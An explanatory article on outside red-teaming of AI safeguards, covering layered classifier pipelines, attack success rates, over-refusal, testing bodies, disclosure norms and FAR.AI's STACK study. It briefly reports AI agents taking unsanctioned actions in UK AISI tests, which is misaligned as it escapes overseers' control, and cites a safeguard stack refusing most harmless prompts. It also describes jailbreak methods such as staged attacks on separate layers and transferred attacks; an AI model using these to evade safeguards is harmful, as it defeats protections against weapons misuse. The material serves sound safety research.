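# Outside red-teaming of AI safeguards: who does it, its norms, and how findings are disclosed

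## What are AI safeguards, and what is outside red-teaming of them?

AI safeguards are the measures that a developer places in and around an AI model to stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers worry most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with cyberattacks, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, contain a good deal of knowledge about both. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. In outside red-teaming, people who do not work for the developer attack the safeguards to find and report weaknesses.

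*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards keep users from drawing harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the defences effective as new attacks appear. The institute also recommends that developers bring in third parties, either to gather evidence on how well the safeguards work or to check the evidence the developer has gathered.

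### One request through the pipeline

Most outside testing concerns system safeguards, and large developers now run several in sequence. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent.

The request first goes to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that labels text as allowed or blocked. In the pipeline McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built for their study *STACK*, the classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the system rejects any request that scores above a set threshold. If the request passes, it goes on to the model, whose developer has trained it to refuse such requests. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier scores the answer, and the user receives it only if the score is below that classifier's threshold.

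Safeguards differ in what they do after blocking a request. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Monitoring happens after the model has answered, so it can't block that answer, but it can show the developer that someone has found a way past the other safeguards. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for signs of jailbreaking. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also combines trained refusals and live classifiers with offline detection, and it makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

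Real pipelines differ from this outline. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, checked requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by getting the model to disguise its answers so that they looked harmless when read alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a fix that uses one classifier to judge each answer together with its request. This change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human red-teamers, but it increased compute use by 50%. To reduce that, Anthropic added a first check that needs little compute, a "probe" that looks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the model computes internally while it generates text. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the more compute-intensive check, and the finished system adds roughly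 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers call this approach defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, but the stack is safe as long as the holes do not line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers" for general-purpose AI. Independence matters because layers that share a weakness can fail together.

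If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, the share of attacks that passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Independence here means that an attack that has passed the first layer is no more likely than any other attack to pass the second. If instead the same 10% of attacks pass every layer, the stack lets through 10%, which is a hundred times as many and the same as one layer would alone, even though each layer still stops 90%. Assuming independence can therefore make a stack look very safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how, under that assumption, techniques that each fail 1% of the time have a joint failure probability of one in ten billion.

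Most real cases lie somewhere between the extremes. For two layers that face the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that gets through:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that pass each layer, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. If each layer misses 10%, the two together let through 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. Correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer, but the layer still helps whenever it blocks something the first one missed.

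There are good reasons to expect some correlation between the layers' failures. Knight and Leveson found that separate teams writing the same program made some of the same mistakes, contrary to what software engineers had hoped. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites this result as a precedent for AI defences. Safeguards also face an adversary, who can look for weaknesses the layers share.

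Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the point by building a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. An automated attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests against the bare model. One of the safeguards, a dedicated guard classifier, cut that to 3% by itself. The researchers then removed it and attacked each of the other six separately. All six failed on 47% of requests, which suggested that the combined stack would let through the same share. When they attacked the assembled stack, it let through 57%. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

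The experiment used small, old models with some very weak safeguards, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial systems. It also did not show that particular safeguards share a blind spot. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. Anthropic reports that its internal probe and its external classifier catch different things, which is some evidence that safeguards in commercial systems can complement each other.

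Testing the parts separately can also make a system look weaker than it is. A prompt that fools the input classifier may still confuse the model or trigger the output classifier, so defeating the input classifier alone shows rather little about what a determined user could get from the product. A layer's score also depends on the attack. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocked every prompt from one family of attacks and none from another. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing the whole system against attackers who know how it fits together.

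### Jailbreaks, success rates and over-refusal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, although organisations set different thresholds for calling one universal. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because a serious weapons project needs more than one answer. Anthropic expects that people working on such a project would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and finding a new jailbreak for each one would slow them down considerably.

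Some bypasses reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. A user can sometimes get a request in this margin through without reaching the harmful behaviour beyond it, and people can then disagree about whether the bypass matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

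Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. One difference is the number of attempts. If an attack has a 5% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, it will work at least once in 40 attempts about 87% of the time. Two teams testing the same attack on the same model could therefore report success rates of 5% and 87%.

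Studies also use different judges. Researchers commonly use a second language model to decide whether an answer was harmful, and these judges are inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge identical prompts twice, its verdict differed on 4.7% of the pairs. Errors of that size hardly matter when one safeguard lets through 3% and another 74%, but they can obscure a difference of a few percentage points.

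Even a well-measured attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack, including the guard classifier, let through only about 2% of attacks, but it also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts. Combining the refusals of the separate layers had predicted 60%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398, far too many for a product anyone could sell.

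Researchers can compare safeguards more fairly by fixing either the refusal rate on harmless queries or the attack success rate. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of every pipeline in *STACK* so that each refused 15% of harmless queries before comparing attack success rates. That refusal rate is too high for most practical uses, and it favoured the defenders.

In automated tests, the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, an increase that Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. The next generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer system, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak.

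Developers do not always publish both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, though it warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released two days later, claims that Astra is better both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but gives no numbers. The 91.5% figure alone does not show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from greater caution.

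### Two neighbouring kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do with its safeguards off or relaxed, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get at those capabilities with the safeguards on. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI obtained its published capability results with a special level of access that ordinary customers don't get.

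In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A finding about what the underlying model can do is relevant to both products, but evidence that Fable 5's classifiers resist attack does not show that Mythos 5 is safe.

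The two kinds of test overlap because a jailbreak can damage the model's performance. Anthropic reports that some jailbreaking methods lowered Claude's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Testers should therefore check whether a jailbroken answer would be useful to an attacker, not just whether the model stopped refusing. The drop varied with the method, so it is only partly reassuring.

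Penetration testing is a separate activity, in which a tester tries to break into an organisation's computers and networks with its permission. For an AI company, the worst outcome of a break-in might be theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could run the model without any classifiers around it. UK AISI's principles for safeguards exclude protection against model theft from their scope. A person testing for jailbreaks doesn't need to break in and can often use the same text box or programming interface as any customer.

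### Access, openness and disclosure

A tester with black-box access can send requests and observe the responses but cannot inspect the system's inner workings. White-box access lets the tester inspect those workings, including the model's weights. Access can also fall between the two. For example, some systems reveal which layer blocked a request, which gives a black-box attacker a useful clue.

"Open" has two meanings in this field. It can describe a pipeline whose code and weights are public, so anyone can run, change and attack it on their own computer, or a test whose results are public. Anthropic's classifiers are proprietary, but the company disclosed that a participant in its public challenge had found one universal jailbreak. A company could also test a public pipeline and keep the results private. McKenzie and colleagues' work is open in both senses.

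Most of the vocabulary for reporting and disclosing flaws comes from software security. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing. An embargo is the agreed period during which those who know about a flaw do not make it public. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws within its stated scope. Safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids a tester from revealing specified information, sometimes including the results, and can remain in force long after the developer has fixed the flaw.

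## Who tests safeguards from outside, and on what terms?

Outside testers range from government institutes, which sometimes receive an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, to hobbyists who use the same chatbot as everyone else. Their terms of access largely determine what they can find and how much of it the public hears.

### Government institutes

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have the deepest access. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

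Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and the law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

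CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was closer to conventional cybersecurity. CAISI found two flaws that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control the agent for the length of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after release, and the developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports.

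Taxpayers fund both institutes, but very unequally. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British government's backing at £360 million, which may cover several years, and CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million.

The institutes can publish, and UK AISI often does. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, and in February 2026 it published an automated attack, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, on the best-defended systems. Details of individual flaws are scarcer. NIST refers readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products had the flaws, for the security improvements that followed the 2025 tests.

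### Non-profits and universities

FAR.AI, the Californian non-profit behind the *STACK* study, tests some models with their developers before release, often under a non-disclosure agreement. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI wrote that it had fully bypassed GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI had mitigated the weakness before release. FAR.AI withheld the details for a disclosure period.

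Once a model is released, FAR.AI can test it through the same programming interface that customers use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the public ranking of safeguards that FAR.AI produced using this kind of access. FAR.AI also tests released models for governments, including the European Union's AI Office, according to *Adam Gleave*, AI Frontiers' profile of its chief executive.

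Most of FAR.AI's money comes from donors. It raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists philanthropic organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters. It also charges developers for testing, at market rates where practical, because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. Its consulting policy, described in *We are committed to transparency*, lets it accept an agreement that keeps it silent about an unreleased model, but not one that would limit its freedom to comment on a public model. It may delay publication to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a flaw before the developer has fixed it, but not to protect a company from competitive harm.

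University groups usually work with open models or ordinary accounts, and research grants pay for most of the work. Academic careers depend on publishing. In 2025, for example, researchers at ETH Zurich published a study of the "jailbreak tax", the drop in answer quality that a jailbreak can cause. Some academic money comes indirectly from developers. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropic partners set up in 2023 with over $10 million, has made grants to the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

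### Testing firms and public competitions

Commercial testing firms work for developers under contract. The client normally decides how much of a private test becomes public, and often publishes only a summary in the document that accompanies a new model. Some firms also run competitions, where much more of the results is public.

The best-known early competition took place, with White House support, in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 people took short turns attacking language models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the challenges concerned false information, bias or leaks of private data rather than help with weapons. The organisers returned in 2024 with a single open model, OLMo, and paid participants who documented flaws in it.

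Later competitions moved online and grew. In 2025 the testing company Gray Swan ran a challenge on AI agents, models that can take actions with software tools. According to Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models, and about 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Participants could keep trying. The organisers hid the models' names during the contest and paid out $171,800 in prizes. UK AISI was the main sponsor, and its staff reviewed participants' appeals against rulings.

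### Customers, rivals and individuals

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may test the safeguards at its own expense, because its users will rely on them. It usually has the access it pays for, and its contract may restrict what it can publish. Amazon is both a customer and a competitor of Anthropic, and one of its findings led to the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

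AI developers also test competitors' models by agreement. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results. A competitor has the skill and computing power to do this well, but it also has a stake in the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for CBRN jailbreaks, and OpenAI opened one for biological misuse of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that applicants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have nevertheless called bounties a potentially useful way to find bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

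Independent jailbreakers have no arrangement with the developer. The most famous calls himself Pliny the Liberator and posts jailbreaks of new models on X, often within hours of release. In August 2025 he claimed to have jailbroken OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on the day they came out. Claims like this can alert a developer quickly, but a few screenshots don't establish how often an attack works or whether the answers are correct.

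| Group | Access | Who pays | What it may publish | Work from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Before and after release; sometimes safeguard prototypes and models without guardrails | UK government | Its own evaluations and research; few details of individual flaws | Tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
| CAISI | Before and after release; developers may reduce or remove safeguards | US government | Its own research; developers have described some of the fixes | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
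| Non-profits (FAR.AI) | Before release by agreement; after release as a customer | Mostly donors and governments, with some developer fees | Little about private tests; its own findings on public models | GPT-5 test, 2025; leaderboard, 2026 |
| University groups | Mostly open models and ordinary accounts | Grants, some with developer money | Usually their own choice | ETH Zurich's "jailbreak tax" study, 2025 |
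| Testing firms and competitions (Gray Swan) | Private access under contract; black-box access for contestants | Developers or sponsors | Private results with the client's consent; overall competition results | Agent challenge with 1.8 million attempts, 2025 |
| Customers and rivals | Customer access, sometimes with safeguards relaxed by agreement | Themselves | Depends on the contract | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 |
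| Bounty participants | A product or test version that the developer selects | Developer, for successful reports | Usually nothing without consent | GPT-5.5 biological bounty, 2026 |
| Independent jailbreakers (Pliny) | Public products and open models, with no inside knowledge | Mostly themselves | Their own choice, at their own legal risk | Claimed jailbreak of gpt-oss, 2025 |

### What outsiders add

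One reason developers use outside testers is their specialist knowledge, even though a developer's own red team knows the system better. Anthropic credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. People with that background may know which piece of information a weapons programme would lack.

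The red-teamer's skill also makes a large difference. Timm and colleagues had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 attacks from a set of known techniques, while a program assembled 1,000 at random from the same set. On the two models that broke, the expert produced about six and thirteen times as many universal jailbreaks as the program, from half as many attacks. If results depend this much on who chooses the attacks, a developer that relies on one team will probably miss some vulnerabilities, though the experiment doesn't show that outsiders are better than employees.

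Outsiders can also make far more attempts. A team of 20 people, each making 100 attempts a day, would need about two and a half years to match the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's competition. Many of those were surely repetitive, but a large crowd will try ideas that a small team wouldn't. Professional testers use such ideas too. Timm and colleagues collected most of their 67 techniques from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, then adapted them because developers tend to block widely shared prompts.

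The remaining argument for outside testing is that outsiders have no stake in whether the safeguards pass. A company preparing a launch has reason to hope they do, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers tend to understate the severity of jailbreaks because admitting a serious one hurts their reputation.

However, outside testers can benefit from finding that safeguards fail. A bounty participant earns nothing unless the attack counts, and a firm that also sells protective software benefits when customers are worried. In the same newsletter, FAR.AI described its GPT-5 findings and asked for up to $4 million a year in additional funding, partly for red-teaming. These incentives are a reason to want evidence that others can check, but they don't make the findings wrong.

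### Why developers limit access

The strongest reason is that deep access is itself dangerous. A model without guardrails can give an attacker the help that safeguards exist to prevent, so a developer has to trust the testers' computer security as well as their intentions. Detailed knowledge of the classifiers would also make an attack easier to design.

Even carefully run tests can go wrong. UK AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests in late July 2026 and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, some of which reached real systems outside the test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute found no harm from these actions, but that the incidents exposed risks from internet access, credentials and reduced safeguards.

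Developers also want to protect unreleased products and trade secrets, while testers need to keep their questions secret. A developer that sees the questions in advance can train the model to refuse them without making it safer in general. *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask and colleagues, calls this a "dual confidentiality dilemma".

A developer could give an outside tester partial access, such as black-box access to a single safeguard. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix, drawn up by participants in a series of expert workshops, that matches types of access to the risks they create, along with possible precautions.

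Keeping an unfixed jailbreak secret protects the public, because an attacker could use the details immediately. The case for secrecy is much weaker after a fix, when a developer could let testers describe the flaw in general terms without publishing the prompts.

### How independent are the testers?

Government institutes depend on developers' cooperation, though not on their money. British testing before release is voluntary, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out a law. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work's two aims as informing governments and helping developers improve their security. An institute that depends on goodwill might soften its criticism. UK AISI has stated publicly that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but the summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the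 safeguards of two models without naming either.

UK AISI also has close ties to other testers. It funded and supported FAR.AI's *STACK* study, and three of the eight authors worked for the institute. *STACK* lists these affiliations on its first page and acknowledges the support. UK AISI lists the study among its own research, on a page that gives the authors and abstract but no funding details.

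This tie does little to weaken the study itself. FAR.AI attacked its own public pipeline, so no commercial product's reputation depended on the outcome, and a sceptic can repeat the work. The tie matters more when people treat several testers' warnings as separate confirmations. UK AISI funded *STACK*, sponsored Gray Swan's competition and appears in FAR.AI's list of donors. Agreement among UK AISI, Gray Swan and FAR.AI is still evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among unconnected testers.

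FAR.AI's position is more awkward because it tests models for developers it also ranks publicly. It has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and worked with Anthropic to fix weaknesses in Claude Opus 4's safeguards. On its 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did far better than those from Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

The method gives some protection against favouritism. Timm and colleagues ran the same pool of attacks on each model and had software score the answers. They screened the newest Claude and GPT models at a medium reasoning setting and the others at a high one. Higher settings generally make a model harder to jailbreak, so this worked against the companies that came out ahead. The researchers also offer an unredacted report to governments and established security researchers, who can check more than the public can.

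A more likely explanation is that the companies with better results had spent more than a year improving their layered safeguards, partly in response to outside tests. But they may have become especially good at stopping the attacks that FAR.AI knows. If so, their models would do better on FAR.AI's test than against an unfamiliar attacker. A second leaderboard from a team that has never worked with either company would help settle this.

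To limit conflicts of interest, FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total. It promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for them, but its policy page doesn't give the figure. It also promises to make clear whether paid work informed its research. The cap extends to money from charities that act on developers' behalf, but FAR.AI doesn't say whether that includes the AI Safety Fund, one of its main supporters in 2025.

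FAR.AI could have applied the disclosure rule when it launched the leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking independent but doesn't mention that FAR.AI has worked with two of the four ranked companies. The technical report's recommendations draw partly on lessons from FAR.AI's red-teaming of frontier models, yet its acknowledgements thank only the two firms that supplied subject experts. FAR.AI hasn't hidden these working relationships, which are public elsewhere, but a sentence beside the ranking would have been better because few readers will look for an old newsletter.

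Commercial firms raise similar questions. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which creates a possible conflict of interest when the firm tests OpenAI's models. Keeping the models anonymous during a contest helps reduce bias, at least among contestants.

Some auditors try not to take any money from developers. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for using their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under that rule, a developer would pay for a test but someone else would choose the tester, so a strict tester would have less reason to fear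 losing the next contract.

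## Why build an open-source safeguard pipeline and attack it in public?

A tester's independence matters less when other people can repeat the test. Outsiders usually can't repeat tests of a commercial safeguard pipeline because the developer keeps the classifiers, their training data and their thresholds secret. Testers often don't know which layer stopped a failed attack, and nobody outside the company can see how close each layer came to catching a successful one.

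The system may also change between tests. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, point out that a provider may put stricter filters on an account it has flagged for repeated violations, so the same attack can give different results from run to run. When they tried standard attacks on the most advanced commercial models, success rates were too close to zero to give them much basis for comparing defences. A result near zero may mean that the safeguards are strong or only that the attacks were the wrong ones, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

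An open pipeline removes these obstacles. Researchers can run it on their own computers, read each classifier's score, repeat an attack on the same version, and replace one classifier while keeping everything else fixed. They also don't need anyone's permission. McKenzie and colleagues write that some of their experiments on Anthropic's safeguards produced so many harmful queries that they would have lost their account if the company hadn't approved the work.

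The public benchmarks AdvBench (2023), HarmBench (2024) and JailbreakBench (2024) had already given researchers shared lists of harmful requests, and HarmBench also included a model for judging the answers. But researchers still needed a common system to attack, which FAR.AI set out to provide.

### How FAR.AI built its stand-in

FAR.AI built the pipeline with researchers from UK AISI, one of whom was also affiliated with the University of Oxford. The team took the basic design from Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. They released the code and the study, *STACK* (McKenzie et al.), in mid-2025. *STACK* appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

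They guarded Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, or weights, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. They put one classifier before the model and one after it. For these classifiers, they tried four open-weight safeguard models, whose developers have published the weights so that anyone can run them: Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard.

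They also made two classifiers without any training, by prompting ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 and a smaller Qwen3, to say whether a piece of text was dangerous. The prompts included a couple of worked examples, and the classifier's score was the model's relative confidence in "yes" and "no". Every classifier was smaller than the model it guarded, since a company would be unlikely to pay for a guard that costs more to run than its product.

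The team held every pipeline to the same 15% limit on refusals of harmless requests. They ran 4,000 such requests through each pipeline, looked for pairs of thresholds that kept total refusals within the limit, and chose a pair for which the two classifiers refused similar shares.

They then attacked each pipeline using two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence, hate and disinformation. ClearHarm, which FAR.AI made, has 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons.

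Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) created ClearHarm because many requests in older sets have innocent versions. One StrongREJECT request, for example, asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Without the word "hate", this is an ordinary programming question that any chatbot will answer, and the answer is still useful for the original purpose. An attack that rewords requests can therefore score well without getting past a safeguard that should have stopped it. ClearHarm is meant to contain only requests that a public chatbot should refuse however the user words them.

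The team produced the set by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for categories and examples while steering it away from information with legitimate uses. The method is quick, but the resulting set is small, in one language, and written largely by one model. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider it large enough for evaluation but not for training.

McKenzie and colleagues used a strict rule for counting an attack as successful. A language model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the original harmful request, and the attack succeeded only if the answer wasn't a refusal and got top marks for being both specific and convincing. This rule gives lower success rates than some that earlier researchers used. It doesn't establish that an answer would work in practice, because a language model can give top marks to an answer that sounds confident but is wrong.

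### Existing attacks and purpose-built guards

The team began with three published attacks, none designed for layered defences. One rephrases a request persuasively, another rewrites it and places it inside an innocent-looking task, and the third tries many random variations of the text. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Classifier in the pipeline | ClearHarm: persuasion | ClearHarm: disguised task | ClearHarm: random variation | StrongREJECT: persuasion | StrongREJECT: disguised task | StrongREJECT: random variation |
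|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% | 65% | 76% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% | 47% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% | 41% | 4% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1% | 9% | 0% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Several purpose-built guards did badly. WildGuard gave no protection against the disguised tasks on ClearHarm, even at a threshold where the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. ShieldGemma was the best of the four purpose-built guards, but Gemma 2 with written instructions beat it, even though Google had made ShieldGemma by training that same model further for content moderation.

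This comparison slightly favours the home-made classifier, because its instructions suit ClearHarm better than a general moderation policy would. They direct it to look specifically for information that could help someone cause harm, which is what ClearHarm tests, and to ignore any innocent purpose the user claims. Even so, a company choosing a safeguard would want to know that a model given a page of instructions can do better than a specialised one, and it could hardly have learned this from tests of secret systems.

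The table also only partly supports the finding by Hollinsworth and colleagues that many jailbreaks did worse on ClearHarm than on older sets. Success rates on ClearHarm were no higher than on StrongREJECT against ShieldGemma and the two home-made classifiers, but every attack did better on ClearHarm against the other three guards and the bare model. ClearHarm seems most useful for telling good classifiers from bad ones. With the persuasion attack, success rates across the pipelines ranged from 0% to 84% on ClearHarm but only from 12% to 57% on StrongREJECT.

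### The staged attack

The team suspected that their pipeline looked like a free and nearly perfect defence against requests for help with weapons mainly because the attacks they had tried were weak. So they wrote a new attack, STACK (short for "staged attack"), which targeted the layers separately. It succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests against the Gemma 2 pipeline.

The 71% comes from the best of four finished attacks, and each request counted as answered if any of 40 rephrasings worked. A real attacker would also keep the best of several attempts, so this is a fair test of whether the pipeline can be broken, but it doesn't estimate how often a single attempt would succeed. When the team repeated the work with other guarded models and with StrongREJECT, the lowest success rate for any combination was above 30%.

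The pipeline still helped, since the ordinary persuasion attack succeeded on 99% of the same requests against the bare model. STACK did worse than the ordinary attack on the bare model because the material needed to get past the classifiers sometimes distracted the model from the question. McKenzie and colleagues think a better attack could reduce this interference, so the success rate could rise above 71%.

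In a second experiment, they prepared the attack on a different pipeline, with Qwen3 classifiers and much simpler instructions, and then used it on the Gemma 2 pipeline. It succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests. Security researchers call this transfer, and it matters because attackers do most of the preparation where the defender can't see it.

McKenzie and colleagues describe the result as initial evidence that someone could design an attack on a pipeline without access to it. But the attacker in the experiment had a slight advantage over a real outsider. To save time, the team chose which versions to use by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, which an outsider couldn't do. They expect that an attacker could make the same choice by testing whole attacks on the whole pipeline, but they didn't try it.

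The computing cost only about $1,000 for the direct attack and about $30 for the transferred one, not counting the considerable cost of earlier experiments. Against a commercial service, the direct attack would also have to get past account monitoring.

### What carries over to commercial systems

The percentages don't carry over to commercial systems, whose models and classifiers are probably much larger than the ones in the study. Companies such as Anthropic also train their classifiers on large amounts of synthetic data, which FAR.AI didn't do. Each of FAR.AI's pipelines used the same underlying model for both classifiers, so the two may well have shared weaknesses, whereas Anthropic's earlier system used two different models.

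The 15% refusal rate for FAR.AI's pipeline can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's newest system refused. FAR.AI's harmless requests included many from a collection of questions that models often refuse by mistake, and ordinary customers ask far fewer of those. The pipeline would almost certainly have refused less than 15% of normal traffic, though still too much for most products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes setting thresholds for some of Anthropic's earlier systems at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Setting FAR.AI's pipeline the same way would allow a much better comparison, though the pipeline would presumably let through more attacks.

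Another difference is that FAR.AI's output classifier read each answer only when it was complete. Commercial services often show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a streaming classifier has to judge the text as it appears. An attacker may therefore see the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. But streaming could also help the defender, since McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack, in the form they tested, wouldn't work against a streaming classifier.

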